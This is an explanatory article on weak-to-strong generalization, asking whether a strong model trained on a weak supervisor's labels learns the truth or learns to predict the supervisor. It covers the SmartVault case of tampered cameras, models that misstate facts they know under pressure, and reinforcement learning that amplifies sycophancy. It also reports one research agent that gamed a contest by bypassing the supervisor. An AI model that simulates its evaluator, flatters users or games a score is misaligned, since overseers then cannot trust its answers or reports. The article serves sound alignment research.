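# Whether a strong model trained by a weak supervisor learns the truth or a model of the supervisor

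## The question and the setup

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns a great deal about the world by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In finetuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of labeled examples of one task. A label might indicate whether a piece of code works, or which of two replies people preferred. The labels come from a supervisor, which may be a person or another model. The supervisor normally knows the task better than the model being trained. In weak-to-strong learning, a capable model (the student) learns from a supervisor that is worse at the task than it is, and some of the supervisor's labels (weak labels) are wrong.

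A strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels could learn to give right answers, using the labels for little more than identifying the task. It could also learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. Developers already finetune chat models on human raters' judgments, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expect later models to produce work that people cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. If finetuning on human judgments produces a predictor of those judgments, the model will reproduce its raters' opinions even when it could give better answers.

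### Two functions that fit the same labels

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a student model trains on the labels. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to show that even error-free labels do not determine what the student learns. The items below are invented but modeled on their example.

| Piece of code | In the training data? | Truth-tracking function | Supervisor-predicting function |
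|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts a list and returns it in order | yes | correct | correct |
| Crashes when the list is empty | yes | faulty | faulty |
| Adds the wrong tax rate to every price | yes | faulty | faulty |
| Fails only when two users save a file at the same instant | no | faulty | correct |
| Works, but looks like a well-known bug | no | correct | faulty |

Given an input, the truth-tracking function outputs what is true, as far as the student knows it, while the supervisor-predicting function outputs what the engineer would say. Both functions match every label on the three training items, so they have the same loss (the measure of misfit to the labels that training reduces). They differ on the two new items. A diagnostic set consists of test items on which the truth differs from the supervisor's predicted answer. Without such items, a high test score could come from either function.

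Friedl and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If an evaluator makes no mistakes on the training data but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator. This result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, and real training is not indifferent. It has an inductive bias, meaning that it favors some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to a well-documented example called simplicity bias, in which neural networks tend to fit simple functions earlier in training than complicated ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the truth or a model of the supervisor is the simpler function for a pretrained student.

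Unlike the table, real weak labels contain mistakes. Some are random. If the engineer hits the wrong key on one item in twenty, nothing in the code predicts which item, so a function that predicts the engineer's most likely answer fits the labels no better than the truth does. Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that they can be predicted from the input, as when the engineer passes any code with tidy comments. A function that predicts the supervisor then fits the labels better than the truth does. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) identifies a common source of such errors, misleading correlations that come from demographic factors or from how the data was collected. Friedl and colleagues prove that when mistakes are learnable in this way, every model that performs optimally in training simulates the evaluator. An actual student trains for a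 limited time on limited data and falls short of the optimum, so the proof does not settle what it will do.

### What is true and what the student believes

The definition says "as far as the student knows it" because a student cannot report a truth it does not know. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The model answers yes because that is its best guess, but the day was overcast. The model has reported what it believes, even though its answer is false.

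*Truthful AI* (2021) separates the two standards. An honest AI system avoids asserting anything it does not believe; a truthful one mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Friedl and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let Y be the quantity in question and y the model's answer. The answer is truthful if

Y = y,

and honest if, for every possible value y′,

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the model observes),

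with the probabilities taken from the model's own picture of the world. Honesty is always within a model's reach and truthfulness is not, though Friedl and colleagues also prove that in suitable environments a capable enough model's honest answers are exactly the true ones. By these definitions the truth-tracking function is the honest one. Experimenters cannot read a student's beliefs directly, so they mostly score answers against known facts, and this works as a test of honesty only on tasks where the student has the relevant knowledge.

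Existing models can hold the right answer and give a different one, and more knowledge does not automatically make them more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, gave models prompts with a reason to misstate a fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The pressure to misstate facts came from the prompts, so these tests provide little evidence about what weak labels teach.

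### The SmartVault

The best-known statement of the problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by running the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for action sequences that lead to footage they would judge good. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In some of them, the diamond disappears but the camera has been tampered with and still shows a diamond.

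A predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict this footage correctly. To extract that information, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on human answers in simple scenarios, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

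Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training. The direct translator turns the predictor's own understanding into an answer in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the same footage and the same actions. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's answer is that it is there. They are the truth-tracking and the supervisor-predicting function for this particular set-up. (Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator", since a supervisor need not be human.)

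Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that the reporter would simply translate, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. They don't claim that training will produce the human simulator, but they worry that nothing in the loss guarantees translation and that any human mistake in the labels favours the simulator. They look for one conceivable case in which a training method fails, and reject the method if they find one. In the case used here, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities. Rejecting a method because of a single case is reasonable if one wants a guarantee, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often real training would go wrong.

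### A weak model in the place of the human

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a way to get numbers. Nobody can yet run the experiment with a superhuman student and human supervisors, so they put a small model in the humans' place and a large one in the student's. The design needs three finetuned models:

- The supervisor is a small pretrained model, which the researchers finetune on true labels. It then labels a fresh set of items, and its answers are the weak labels.
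- The student is a large pretrained model, which they finetune on the weak labels.
- The ceiling is the same large pretrained model, finetuned on true labels. Its accuracy stands for what the student could do if it used everything it knows.

They ran this with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. To compare results across tasks they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

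PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, they typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. On reward modelling they usually recovered only about a tenth.

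PGR is calculated from accuracy alone, so it does not show how closely the student imitates the supervisor. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no items and, with the scores above, the supervisor gets 40 wrong and the student gets 30 wrong. If the supervisor also made all 30 of the student's mistakes, the two agree on 90 items. If the student instead corrects 20 of the supervisor's mistakes and makes 10 new ones, they agree on only 70. The PGR is 0.5 in both cases. Burns and colleagues therefore also report student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer, and look separately at the items the supervisor got wrong.

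Researchers still use the design. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a contest between people and AI agents that used it, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. One of the agents' best methods gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and bypassed the supervisor. The researchers disqualified that entry, which shows that a high PGR need not mean the student learned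 anything from the weak labels.

Researchers can also look for evidence in the student's internal activations by training a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that tests whether some piece of information can be read from them. Burns and colleagues trained probes with true labels on a subset of their language tasks. Probes on the pretrained model reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on true labels. When the researchers finetuned the model on weak labels before training the probes, the probes reached 78%, closing 60% of that gap. Finetuning on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations. These probes were also clearly more accurate than the answers of students finetuned on the weak labels alone.

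### Between the two functions

A real student rarely matches either the truth-tracking function or the supervisor-predicting function exactly. A PGR of 0.5 implies that the student has corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes but still falls short of what it could do. The two functions are best seen as the ends of a range, and a student's position in that range can differ from one kind of mistake to another.

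Since the strong model is trained on the supervisor's labels, any departure from imitating the supervisor needs explaining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the explanations theorists have offered so far: the strong model can represent more than the supervisor, its training includes stronger regularization (constraints that discourage a close fit), or its training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors.

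*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows how partial copying works in a setting simple enough for exact results. If the truth is f and the supervisor's error is e, the student trains on the labels f + e. The student is a linear learner that can express only some functions, and P is the operation that keeps the expressible part of whatever it trains on, so it learns P(f + e) = Pf + Pe. If it can express the truth in full, Pf equals f, and its remaining error is Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can express. The size of the supervisor's error therefore does not determine the size of the student's. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can express the largest component of the supervisors' error.

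The result covers linear learners, and Li and Cai note that it doesn't extend to finetuning a whole network. If something similar holds for finetuning, it matters a good deal whether the supervisor is a small model or a person. A large language model may contain little that corresponds to a small model's particular mistakes. But it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than the small models' mistakes in their experiments.

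## Why fitting the supervisor's labels rewards predicting the supervisor

When a supervisor's mistakes are systematic, a function that predicts the supervisor fits the labels better than the truth does. The loss formula gives the size of that advantage.

### What minimizes the loss

The usual loss for this kind of training is cross-entropy. For each item, the student gives every possible answer a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the label. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1 on the label gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/10 gives about 3.3 bits.

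Take one input, such as a particular piece of code. Let p(y) be the probability that the supervisor labels it y, and q(y) the probability that the student gives to y. The student's expected loss on this input is

Σ p(y) log [1/q(y)].

Since 1/q(y) equals 1/p(y) times p(y)/q(y), the logarithm splits in two and the expected loss becomes

Σ p(y) log [1/p(y)] + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The sum on the left is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the supervisor's answer is given the input. The student cannot change it. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q differs from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every answer. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's, whatever the true answer is.

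The same algebra applies when the labels are probabilities. On their yes-or-no language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the student on the small model's probabilities (such as 70% yes) instead of its answers. The loss is then lowest when the student outputs those same probabilities.

### Deterministic supervisors, random errors and pools of raters

A trained model that always gives its top answer assigns the same label to the same input every time. The entropy of its labels given the input is therefore zero, and exact imitation brings the loss to zero. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that this is the normal situation when one model labels data for another. The supervisor gets certain inputs wrong every time rather than making random errors, so it seems that a powerful enough student should reproduce its labels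 exactly.

Lang and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that consists of two rules for judging reviews: a text containing "incredible" is positive, and one containing "horrible" is negative. A student that classifies text by adding up a weight for each word can put large weights on those two words and zero on the rest. It then fits every label without learning anything beyond the rules. They also trained a classifier on the same labels using a pretrained language model's representation of the text, and it did better than the rules. The outcome therefore depends on the student as well as on the loss.

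Random errors are less harmful. If an engineer hits the wrong key on a tenth of the items, regardless of the code, p is 0.9 for the true answer and 0.1 for the false one. The student with the lowest loss copies those probabilities, so its most likely answer is the true one. On yes-or-no questions, this holds as long as each input is mislabeled less than half the time. A low average error rate isn't enough, because a supervisor that is wrong 10% of the time overall may be wrong every time on a tenth of the inputs.

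Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that where the most common label is the true one, training as if every label were correct is close to the best method in the worst case. Errors still slow learning. To get equally close to the truth on yes-or-no questions, a student needs, by their bound, about 16 times as many labels from a supervisor with 40% random errors as from one with 10%.

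Human labels often come from a pool of raters, with one rater for each item. Even if every rater is perfectly consistent, p(y) is the share of the pool that would answer y, as long as the input doesn't reveal who labeled it. Suppose 70% of raters would pass a faulty piece of code. A student minimizes its expected loss, at 0.88 bits, by giving "correct" a probability of 70%. A student that recognized the fault and gave "faulty" a probability of 90% would have an expected loss of 2.37 bits. More labels from the same pool would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise.

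Zhu and colleagues also show that if the most common label may be wrong on some share of the inputs, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below half of that share on yes-or-no questions. But a pretrained student has other information about which answers are true, and the hope for weak-to-strong learning depends on that information.

### The cost of the truth in bits

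An invented example shows how strong the pressure towards predicting the supervisor can be. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 10% are wrong, and a sufficiently detailed model of the supervisor would predict every mistake. Compare that model with a truth-tracking function that is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the labels turn out as it predicts. It has the right answer to every item and allows for one label in ten being wrong, without being able to tell which. It gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is

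0.9 × log (1/0.9) + 0.1 × log (1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits a label.

Over 1,000 labels that comes to 469 bits. The exact supervisor-predicting function has no loss at all.

Judged by loss alone, the supervisor-predicting function is better, however complicated it is. The minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, also counts complexity. It favors the hypothesis with the smallest total of the bits needed to describe the hypothesis and the bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. By this criterion, the supervisor-predicting function is still better if its description is less than about 469 bits longer than that of the truth-tracking function, which is about 59 characters of plain text at 8 bits each.

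The threshold grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the description length stays the same. The table gives the number of extra bits at which the two functions would tie if all the mistakes were predictable.

| Share of labels that are wrong | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 469 | 4,690 | 469,000 |
| 1% | 81 | 808 | 80,800 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 114 | 11,400 |

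With enough labels, a model of the supervisor saves more bits in predicting them than it takes to describe, even if the description is long. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, however, the model has the same loss as the truth-tracking function, 0.469 bits per label, so the extra description saves nothing. The description only has to cover what the student doesn't already represent, so a student that can already predict human opinion may need very few bits to point to that ability.

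It's less clear that neural networks minimize this total length. Krestnikov (2026) notes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that minimizing cross-entropy minimizes the length of a code for the data. That is only one of the two lengths, so any preference for functions with short descriptions has to come from the inductive bias of training.

Krestnikov tried to measure such a preference by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The false solutions came from a rule that shifted the result of a multiplication by a number from a fixed table, which had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models favored short descriptions, the correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all the false answers the table could produce, should have risen as the table grew. In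 the largest model, with 86 million parameters, the share was lower with 64 entries (51.3%) than with one (55.6%).

Krestnikov found an apparent gain, to 71.8%, when counting only the one false answer in the training data. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over several false answers, and this measure ignores most of them. The models were small and had no pretraining, so the result may not carry over to finetuning a large model. But it is a reason to treat the bit counts as showing how the pressure grows with errors and labels, not as predicting when a student will start to imitate its supervisor.

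### Biases that are cheap to learn

A student can lower its loss without modeling the whole supervisor. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong, but most of the mistakes have one cause: the engineer tends to pass any faulty code with tidy comments. Faulty code of this kind makes up 10% of the inputs, and the engineer mislabels 80% of it. On everything else the error rate is about 2.2%. A function that has the right answers and also recognizes this group can use a different error rate for each part, which gives an average loss of

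0.1 × 0.722 + 0.9 × 0.154 ≈ 0.211 bits a label.

Recognizing the group saves about 0.26 bits per label, more than half of what a perfect model of the engineer would save. The model can do this by describing one feature of the code, but it would have to predict each of the other mistakes to save the remaining 0.21 bits. By the description-length criterion, a bias that is predictable and short to describe, like this one, is worth learning first.

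The resulting student would be right about most code and wrong about faulty code with tidy comments, where "correct" is the more likely label. Its accuracy would be 90%, the same as the engineer's, so its PGR would be 0. It would avoid the engineer's scattered mistakes, which affect 2% of all items, but make new mistakes on another 2%, because it would apply the engineer's bias more consistently than the engineer does.

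A milder bias would make the student less confident about code in the group without changing its answers. If the engineer mislabeled only 40% of the group, with the overall error rate still at 10%, recognizing the group would save about 0.05 bits a label, but the correct label would still be the most likely one everywhere.

### Labels without mistakes

If the supervisor makes no mistakes on the training data, predicting the truth and predicting the supervisor both give zero loss, so inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Adding more labels of the same kind would not change this.

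Careful labeling can shrink the penalty for telling the truth, but it can't make the truth fit the labels better than predicting the supervisor does. In the table above, reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% cuts the penalty on 1,000 labels from 469 bits to 81, and removing the last mistakes cuts it to zero. Telling the truth would give a lower loss only on an item where the label was right and the supervisor's answer was wrong, and no such item exists because the label is the supervisor's answer. Developers could have a better judge label the items the supervisor gets wrong, but then a student could fit the data by predicting the better judge.

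For this reason, Christiano and colleagues consider inductive bias a more fundamental obstacle than labeling errors. If training favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a small number of mistakes, though that number may be very small. Suppose the truth-tracking function is 100 bits shorter than the supervisor-predicting one. By the same arithmetic as before, with 1,000 labels it keeps its advantage until roughly 13 are wrong. With 100,000 labels it loses the advantage at about 7 mistakes, because locating each mistake takes more bits when there are more labels.

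Christiano and colleagues think that developers could perhaps reach an error rate of one in a billion with realistic levels of care. One of their proposals is to compare two answers during training and penalize one only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse, rather than penalize every departure from a human answer. A true answer would then be penalized only when the person is confident but mistaken. An AI critic could make such mistakes rarer by pointing out how the person might be wrong. They also suggest learning methods that need less data, since a student that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

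Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is less optimistic. Christiano and colleagues cite him as expecting that, for a powerful enough system, the best way to predict the labels will always involve modeling the person who gives them. Even if he is wrong, these proposals would at best make telling the truth fit the labels as well as predicting the supervisor does.

### Training against a learned reward

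The training of chat models often includes a further step. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply the raters will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its replies get high scores from the reward model. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

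where r is the score. Developers fit the scores with cross-entropy, so the derivation above applies to the reward model, and it learns to predict the raters. Burns and colleagues studied only this step in their reward-modeling experiments and left out the reinforcement learning.

The chat model itself does not learn to match anyone's answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes departures from the original model. The best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

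original probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of the optimization. Because the score is in the exponent, a slight preference among raters can become a near certainty in the model.

Suppose a user states a false belief, 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it, and the original model agrees 30% of the time. The trained model agrees 39% of the time with β = 1, 76% with β = 5, and 96% with β = 10. A model that only predicted the raters' choice would assign a 60% probability to their preferring the reply that agrees.

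If 60% of raters instead preferred the correction, then by the same formula, training with β = 10 would reduce agreement from 30% to under 1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore nearly eliminate the influence of scattered rater errors while making errors that most raters share much more frequent in the model's answers.

Shapira and colleagues add that the shift is small when the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training has little to amplify. They also note that a reward model that scores corrections higher on average may not prevent the problem, because under strong optimization a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

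### Limited data and short training

Burns and colleagues reason that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Most of their students had PGRs well above zero, so those students had not reached the minimum of the loss.

Li and Cai restate a known result for squared loss. If a student finds the closest fit to the supervisor's labels within a linear class of functions, and that class contains the truth, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, so all of the improvement comes from failing to fit the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), Xu, Yao and colleagues derive a similar relation between improvement and misfit under weaker assumptions, and their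 analysis extends to cross-entropy.

Misfit helps only if it is concentrated on the supervisor's mistakes. Lang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose that most inputs similar to a mislabeled one have correct labels, and that the student tends to treat similar inputs alike. To copy the mistake, the student would have to get many of those similar inputs wrong too, which would raise its loss. Copying becomes easy when the mislabeled inputs form a group of their own that the student can recognize, as with the tidy comments.

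Short training can have a similar effect, because a student may learn the correct pattern before it learns the mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a small two-layer image network that learns from a linear one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can then make it worse. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in reward modeling when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. That is too early for classic overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly, and the student was instead learning mistakes that carried over to new items.

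## How far strong students copy weak models' mistakes

Later work on copying starts from measurements by Burns and colleagues. Their largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as their smallest. With plain finetuning on the weak labels, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin varied widely by task.

| Task | Passes over the weak labels | PGR with plain finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
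|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | up to 2 | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | 1 | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | little improvement |

The chess results show most clearly that weak labels can make a strong model worse. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the models could solve some puzzles before finetuning. After finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students were worse at the puzzles than before.

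### Overfitting to the weak labels

Students' accuracy on reward modeling often peaked before the end of a single pass over the data, so Burns and colleagues measured how much performance students lost by training past their peak. They compared each student at the end of training with the same student at its most accurate point, judged by true test labels. Stopping at that point would typically have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true accuracy.

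Developers could not use this stopping rule in practice, because it needs true labels to show when accuracy peaks, and they rely on a weak supervisor because the hard items have no true labels. They could instead stop when the student best matches the supervisor on held-out items, but on the language tasks this left students about 10 points of PGR short of the best stopping point. Copied mistakes count as agreement with the supervisor, so agreement can keep rising while accuracy falls. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, concludes that developers need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check how a student has generalized.

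Accuracy can fall late in training because the student picks up the supervisor's mistakes. In the small image networks that Oh and colleagues analyze, a student stopped at the right time already fits every correctly labeled training item, although its training loss is still large. Accuracy can also fall because the student loses something it knew before. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student network that learned a difficult feature in pretraining that its supervisor lacks. Weak labels can teach this student an easier feature that the task also needs, but too much training on them can make it forget the difficult one. Something similar may have happened to the chess students that ended up worse than they started.

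More labels from the same supervisor can also hurt. In the simplest setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a linear student trains until it fits all its labels exactly, and it beats its supervisor only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. It learns too little about the task if it has too few labels, and inherits the supervisor's errors if it has too many. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which a student language model's advantage over its supervisor similarly shrank towards zero beyond some number of labels.

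### Counting the copied mistakes

A fall in accuracy is indirect evidence of copying. Student-supervisor agreement is more direct, and on yes-or-no tasks it gives the exact share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. Let e be the supervisor's error rate, c the share of its errors that the student copies, and r the share of its correct answers that the student also gives. If the supervisor is wrong on a yes-or-no item and the student disagrees, the student must be right. Therefore

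accuracy = (1 − e)r + e(1 − c)

agreement = (1 − e)r + ec.

The first term is the same in both lines, so subtracting gives

accuracy − agreement = e(1 − 2c).

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 80% accurate, and the two agree on 80% of items. The left side is zero and e is 0.3, so c is one half. Out of 100 items, the student copies 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, corrects the other 15, and gets 5 items wrong that the supervisor had right. If agreement were 90% at the same accuracies, c would be two thirds.

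The student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor only if it copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. (When there are more than two possible answers, as in chess, a student can reject the supervisor's wrong answer and still be wrong, so the formula overstates c.)

Burns and colleagues found that, with plain finetuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, on all three tasks and at all model sizes. A student that copied no mistakes could agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so these students must have copied some. The researchers report that agreement fell below the student's own accuracy in only a handful of settings, all of which added a loss term that encourages confident disagreement with the supervisor. This suggests that under plain finetuning, students usually copied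 at least half of their supervisors' mistakes.

When a student disagrees with its supervisor, however, it may be making a new mistake rather than correcting one. On yes-or-no tasks, the number of disagreements is the number of corrected mistakes plus the number of new ones, while the student's gain in accuracy is the first minus the second. In the worked case, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 20 items but gets only 10 more right than its supervisor does.

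On yes-or-no tasks, the student's gain is at most its disagreement with the supervisor, but under squared loss the gain can be at least the misfit. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves the squared-loss result without requiring a linear student, as long as any weighted average of two functions available to the student is also available to it. The student must still be able to express the truth and find the closest fit to the weak labels, and a finetuned classifier is not guaranteed to do either.

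### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less on all three tasks, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels, errors included. Agreement fell especially steeply on items the supervisor got wrong, and it also fell when they measured it by cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers. They call this inverse scaling, a term for performance that gets worse as models grow, because larger students were worse at imitating the supervisor, which is what the loss trained them to do.

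Their explanation is that a pretrained model may find it hard to fit the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least when finetuning data is limited. They point to similar findings in knowledge distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs and students often fail to match their teachers closely even with enough capacity. They also expect the result to depend on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, and initial experiments with artificial errors support this.

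Part of the trend arises because a more accurate student will repeat fewer mistakes whatever it learns from. If the student and supervisor make mistakes independently on yes-or-no questions, a student that is 80% accurate will share 20% of the supervisor's mistakes by coincidence, and one that is 95% accurate will share 5%. Inverse scaling is good evidence that these students did not use their extra capacity to model the supervisor, but it is not good evidence that larger students are less influenced by weak labels. To show that, one would need to compare each student with the same model trained on true labels, using only the items the supervisor got wrong.

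### Separating copying from coincidence

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four open supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students, and 86.3% for the same students trained on true labels, which gives a PGR of about 0.46.

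They then looked at the test items that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on true labels. When trained on weak labels instead, students answered 71.9% of these correctly. If the tasks kept their original yes-or-no format, the students repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%.

This figure may be too low for plain finetuning, because Goel and colleagues used the loss that encourages confident disagreement. It may also somewhat overstate copying, because the comparison uses only items that one training run on true labels got right. A second such run would probably have missed a few of them.

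Students also learned correct answers from the weak labels. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the students trained on weak labels were right 42.2% of the time. A student could in principle beat the usual ceiling by learning more of the supervisor's correct answers. Goel and colleagues put the combined ceiling at 89.2%. A student that agreed less with its supervisor on all items would lose the supervisor's correct answers along with its mistakes.

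To compare the mistakes of any two models, they start from an existing measure called error consistency. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make mistakes independently, the expected share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is then

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A score of 0 means no more overlap than accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means complete overlap. In the example above, the expected overlap is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the observed overlap is 0.80, so the score is about 0.47.

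Goel and colleagues extend error consistency to a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses the probabilities the models give each answer, so two models that give "yes" 49% and 51% count as nearly alike. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. On yes-or-no tasks with only the top answers recorded, CAPA reduces to error consistency. Neither measure corrects for difficulty, so if some questions mislead every model, two models can score high even though neither learned from the other.

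Goel and colleagues found that the more similar a supervisor's and a student's mistakes were before training, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this came from differences in accuracy, but the correlation was still statistically significant (−0.35) after they controlled for the accuracy gap. Weak labels presumably can't correct a mistake that both models make. Comparing supervisors only with one another is less useful for predicting how a student will do. Li and Cai prove that for a class of linear students, even complete knowledge of how the supervisors' errors overlap leaves a range of possible student errors.

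Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Capable models at about the same level may therefore be poor at correcting one another. The trend is compatible with inverse scaling, in which the student grew while the supervisor stayed the same.

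### Results with open models

Other groups have confirmed that students usually outperform their supervisors, though by widely varying amounts. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. It scored students only against the true labels, so its results do not show whether larger students copy fewer mistakes.

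For mathematics, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained students on worked solutions written by smaller models. PGR with plain finetuning varied widely:

| Student | Supervisor | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek 67B | DeepSeek 7B Chat | 0.51 | 0.66 |

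Shi and colleagues say the low scores come from overfitting to wrong solutions. When they kept only the questions that the supervisor answered consistently over ten attempts, the lowest of these scores rose from 0.07 to 0.99. This fits their explanation, but filtering also changes which questions the student sees.

The scores are also less precise than they look. The reported accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling for Llama 3 on GSM8K were less than six percentage points apart. With 1,319 test questions, ordinary sampling error in the student's accuracy alone could change that PGR by about 0.2.

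The problem persists in newer models. Wen and colleagues got a low PGR from hand-tuned methods on chat preferences, and most of those methods reached only about 0.2 in tests that also covered mathematics and code.

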